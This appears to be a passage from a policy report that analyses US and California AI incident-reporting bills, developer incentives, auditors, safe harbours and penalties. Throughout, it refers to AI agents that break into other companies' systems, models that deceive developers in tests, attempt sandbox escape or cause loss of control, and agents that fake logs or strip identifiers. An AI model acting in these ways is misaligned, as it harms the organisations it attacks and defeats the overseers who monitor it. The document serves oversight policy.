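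A developer can escape a trigger that depends on one number by changing that number. Adding a second threshold helps only if exceeding either one triggers the duty. Suppose getting below a compute threshold would cost a developer $33 million, and getting below a spending threshold would cost another $100 million. If the law covers only developers above both thresholds, the developer can escape for $33 million. If it covers developers above either one, escaping costs $133 million, and a developer facing $50 million in compliance costs would do better to comply.

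Federal bills have tended to use the weaker form. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. The bill would therefore exclude an unreleased model, however dangerous, because its operator has earned nothing from offering it.

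Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would probably not have covered that breach.

The FRONTIER Act attaches its heavier duties to companies. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The June draft relied on annual revenue of $500 million, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The new test would cover a lab that had spent $3 billion but earned only $60 million. A lab with no revenue would still fall outside both tiers, because a company has to meet the revenue threshold as well as the spending one.

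The FRONTIER Act would make some familiar accounting and timing tricks less useful. It counts development spending however a company treats it in its accounts, and officials would apply the test every month. Under SB 53, a developer that moves a contract from December to January might avoid becoming "large" for a whole year, while the same move under the FRONTIER Act would delay the label by about a month.

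The bill's drafting leaves other loopholes. The bill counts a company's affiliates but defines them by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary the company owns directly. Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI recommended that lawmakers also consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint". Those measures are more closely tied to danger, but developers can't know them before training, and they usually run the evaluations themselves. Company size is more useful for deciding which developers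 have to answer questions than for deciding which models are safe.

### Reporting near misses and internal tests

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects. It counts near misses as well as events that caused harm. A rule covering near misses would give officials information they could use before anyone gets hurt.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was injured. They would have 72 hours from when they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. This wording would have made the Hugging Face breach much harder to leave unreported, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either.

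Arnold and Llerena think that either loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should be required, because both are hard to prove. They would base reporting on what is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, which could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capability, and failures of safety or security. They would require short reports for many kinds of event and use the narrow definitions only for more demanding disclosures.

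This arrangement could change a developer's incentives even in doubtful cases. In the earlier example, a full report cost $5 million and a corrected label cost $21 million. There was a 40% chance that anyone looked at the event and, if they did, a 25% chance that they disagreed with the developer, so saying nothing cost $2.1 million on average.

Now suppose the law also requires developers to file a short notice of any near miss, and that filing it costs $0.2 million. The event is plainly a near miss, so a reviewer would object to silence 90% of the time, and silence costs about $7.6 million on average. If the developer files only the notice, an official is certain to review the event. The chance that the official decides a full report was due is still 25%, so this option costs about $5.5 million on average. The full report, at $5 million, is now the cheapest choice.

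Companies would still report some doubtful incidents as near misses, because understating a disclosed event would probably embarrass them less than hiding it. But officials would at least know about these incidents.

The obvious worry is that officials would drown in notices, since models mislead their developers so often in tests. A law could deal with this by sorting events by where they happened and how far they went:

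| Event | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer, but everything stays inside the test environment | A count in a periodic summary |
| A model tries to get out, or tries to break into someone else's system, and fails | A short notice |
| A model gets into someone else's system, or its developer loses control of it | A prompt notice, then a full report |

Arnold and Llerena favour several parts of this approach, including periodic reports and a simple first notice when a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Developers would still argue about which row an event belonged in, but the difference between rows is smaller than the present difference between filing a report and filing nothing.

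Reporting duties might also discourage testing, especially if developers had to report every alarming result. The table reduces this risk by basing the duty on containment rather than on the purpose of the test. A developer could run any number of tests with alarming results and report only a count, provided nothing escaped containment. Some cases would remain hard to classify, such as a model that left its sandbox but stayed on the developer's own network.

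A wider duty need not burden small firms much either. The FRONTIER Act's incident rule applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Yearly audits begin at the "large" tier, and continuing outside assessments begin at the "very large" tier. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Representative Scott Franklin argued that tying coverage to investment spares start-ups. That argument will weaken as more companies pass the compute threshold, but a short notice would still cost little compared with a training run of that size.

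California's recommendations would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline will achieve little if it still starts only when a developer "discovers" an incident. Adopting the "reasonable belief" wording used by New York and Illinois would probably help more than shortening the deadline.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the monitoring would look for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

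OpenAI gave mostly political reasons. It called SB 53 an "important foundation" and suggested that, without a federal framework, state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. Engadget called the request a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. Engadget presumably meant SB 1047, since SB 53 dates from 2025.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for making the proposal, though these don't make it a bad one. After the breach it had to pay for much more monitoring anyway, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. A company that expects stricter rules may also prefer to suggest the wording itself.

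The word "could" is useful because it covers near misses, but the wording is narrow because the conduct has to threaten both security controls and confidential information. It fits the Hugging Face breach well but fits the German wiki case poorly, because the agents' posts there were public. In the passage Engadget quotes, the proposed duty is also only to monitor, not to report what the monitoring finds. Monitoring would make it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know, but California would still need a wider definition of an incident to receive reports of the findings.

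### Letting someone else apply the label

Regulators can take some decisions away from developers by writing the test in advance. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain how it decides whether it has "substantially modified" a model. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials 180 days to set criteria for this and for what counts as a material change to a safety framework. Developers would still be the first to apply the criteria but would no longer choose them.

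Lawmakers could also make developers show why a rule doesn't apply to them. The EU already presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. An incident law could presume that any unauthorised entry into another company's systems is reportable, and let the developer file reasons why it isn't. The state would then have a record of the event even if it accepted those reasons. The developer would win fairly often, though, because it has the logs and most of the expertise.

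Outside assessors could narrow that gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. It would have access to unredacted records and would have to disclose any limits on what it saw. But the bill's list of contents for these reports doesn't include a check on how the developer labelled individual incidents. Having the assessor review a sample of events that the developer had ruled out would improve the reports with little extra work.

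An assessor that depends on developers for work may hesitate to contradict them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. To address this, California's recommendations propose that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would stop developers from picking lenient auditors, but auditors and developers' staff would still come from the same small group of specialists. Some contributors to the Carnegie report, for example, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

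There may also be too few assessors. The advocacy group ARI objected that the market the FRONTIER Act relies on would take years to set up, while the July text would have overridden state laws immediately. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The September accord between Trump and the companies' leaders was voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

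The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Officials would then have their own evidence about a model, instead of the developer's account of it. However, most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and the government would have to recruit the evaluators.

### Safe harbours, confidentiality and penalties

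A safe harbour protects a company from some or all of the legal consequences of an event if it reports the event early and honestly. GovAI recommends piloting one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports protection from liability, because developers are reluctant to disclose information that could be used against them. For a voluntary scheme, the paper also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

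Waiving California's $1 million penalty wouldn't persuade many developers to report, since reputational damage and lawsuits cost far more. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer now has to consider that reporting a similar event could help someone sue it.

Full immunity would make reporting much more attractive, but victims such as Hugging Face would lose their claims, and a careless developer could avoid liability by reporting quickly. Lawmakers could instead stop litigants from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving victims free to prove their case in other ways. Several American states did something similar for environmental audits. A developer that left known facts out of its report should lose the protection. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to file early reports that disclose little.

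Confidentiality can encourage developers to report candidly. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to officials who need them and publish only combined figures. It would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, so several authorities would see a developer's label instead of one. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share more under this kind of protection. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from passing on assessments of companies' internal AI use, since federal agencies may be best placed to act on them. But wider sharing increases the risk of leaks, which could make developers write more cautiously.

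The FRONTIER Act would also penalize failure to report more heavily. It sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, as California does, but counts each day as a separate violation and covers every frontier developer. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of correction, the penalty had to reach $30 million before reporting was financially worthwhile. Under the daily rule, the maximum penalty would reach that amount after 30 days.

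A daily penalty can discourage a developer from disclosing an old mistake. If it realises after 100 days that it should have reported an event, coming forward could expose it to a $100 million fine. A safe harbour would help, for example by cancelling most of the accumulated penalty if the developer corrects its label before anyone else raises the matter.

The July bill's ban on false statements is weaker than SB 53's. It covers only statements in a model's transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, so it would not cover a misleading press statement about an incident.

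### Records, whistleblowers and investigators

Officials can't check a decision if the developer kept no record of it. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. A useful minimum would be the relevant logs and a line or two on every event that staff considered reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers and their assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but this would preserve only the part of this evidence that the assessor had used.

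If records can be used against a company, its lawyers may tell staff to write less down, much as the risk of a fine can discourage it from investigating. A duty to keep a log counters this, because an empty log at a company running millions of agent tasks would look suspicious.

Whistleblowers can fill some gaps in the records. California's recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Contracting firms ran some of the tests that led to break-ins in 2026, so their staff may be the only people outside the developer who know what happened. But they may not know everything, and an official would still need the developer's records to judge the incident.

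It would also help if victims could tell whose agent had attacked them, because the developer would then take a much bigger risk by staying silent. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the federal standards agency for guidance on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But a system that relied on agents to identify themselves would fail when it mattered most, since an agent that fakes its logs could also remove its identifier. Network records that the agent can't edit would be more reliable.

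Someone then needs the power to investigate. GovAI points out that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event, so no reporting form can replace the power to ask for them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, even if the developer hadn't labelled an event a critical safety incident.

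### Bans and approvals that depend on a label

These remedies become harder to apply when a label can stop a product. Suppose a report still costs $5 million, but also brings a 2% chance of an order that costs the developer $500 million in lost sales. The expected cost of reporting rises to $15 million. If the developer stands to lose $21 million when someone corrects the label, reporting now pays only when the chance of correction is above about 71%, up from 24%.

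Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* takes this to an extreme. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also target traits it treats as precursors to superintelligence. It would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

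The threat of prison may deter executives whom a fine wouldn't, because they would serve the sentence themselves. But those executives also decide which tests to run, and a test that revealed a banned trait could end the company. The label is also open to dispute. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the press release refers to AI that exceeds it across most domains. A model that equalled people at many kinds of work would meet the first description but not the second.

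By contrast, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have a federal centre track how well AI systems can develop new models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Developers have much less reason to hide that ability if it is only tracked, but tracking alone won't restrict what they do.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases any advanced model, whether or not the developer labels it dangerous. Developers would then have a reason to exploit the definitions of words such as "advanced" and "release". A developer could keep its strongest model for internal use, which would be lawful if the duty applied only to release. The SAFE AI Act covers internal deployment too, but it would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. A developer near the limit would then gain by testing its new model less thoroughly, unless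 the government's evaluators chose the tests.

A heavy duty on a company can also distort labels. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that an AI company worth $1 billion or more should need Congress's approval to operate. Her framework doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A cloud provider that also trains models would have a strong incentive to emphasise its cloud business, and a growing start-up might understate its valuation.

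Supporters of strong rules can reasonably reply that honest reports are of limited use if nobody can act on them. Schiff argues that profit and global competition make voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Developers also benefit from the claim that gentle rules make them more candid, so it deserves some suspicion when they make it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

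Heavy consequences make more sense when someone other than the developer applies the label and gathers the evidence. They also discourage reporting less when developers can predict how far the consequences will go. California's recommendations would allow an emergency shutdown only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the imminent danger passed, and developers could challenge it in court. A developer could then report a minor incident with little fear of losing its product.

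Governments could also separate the office that receives reports from the one that can stop a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considered how systems run by regulators differ from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A non-regulatory agency might receive more reports, but it would have to forward any that showed an imminent danger to the regulator, so the developers with the most alarming incidents would still have the most reason not to report them.
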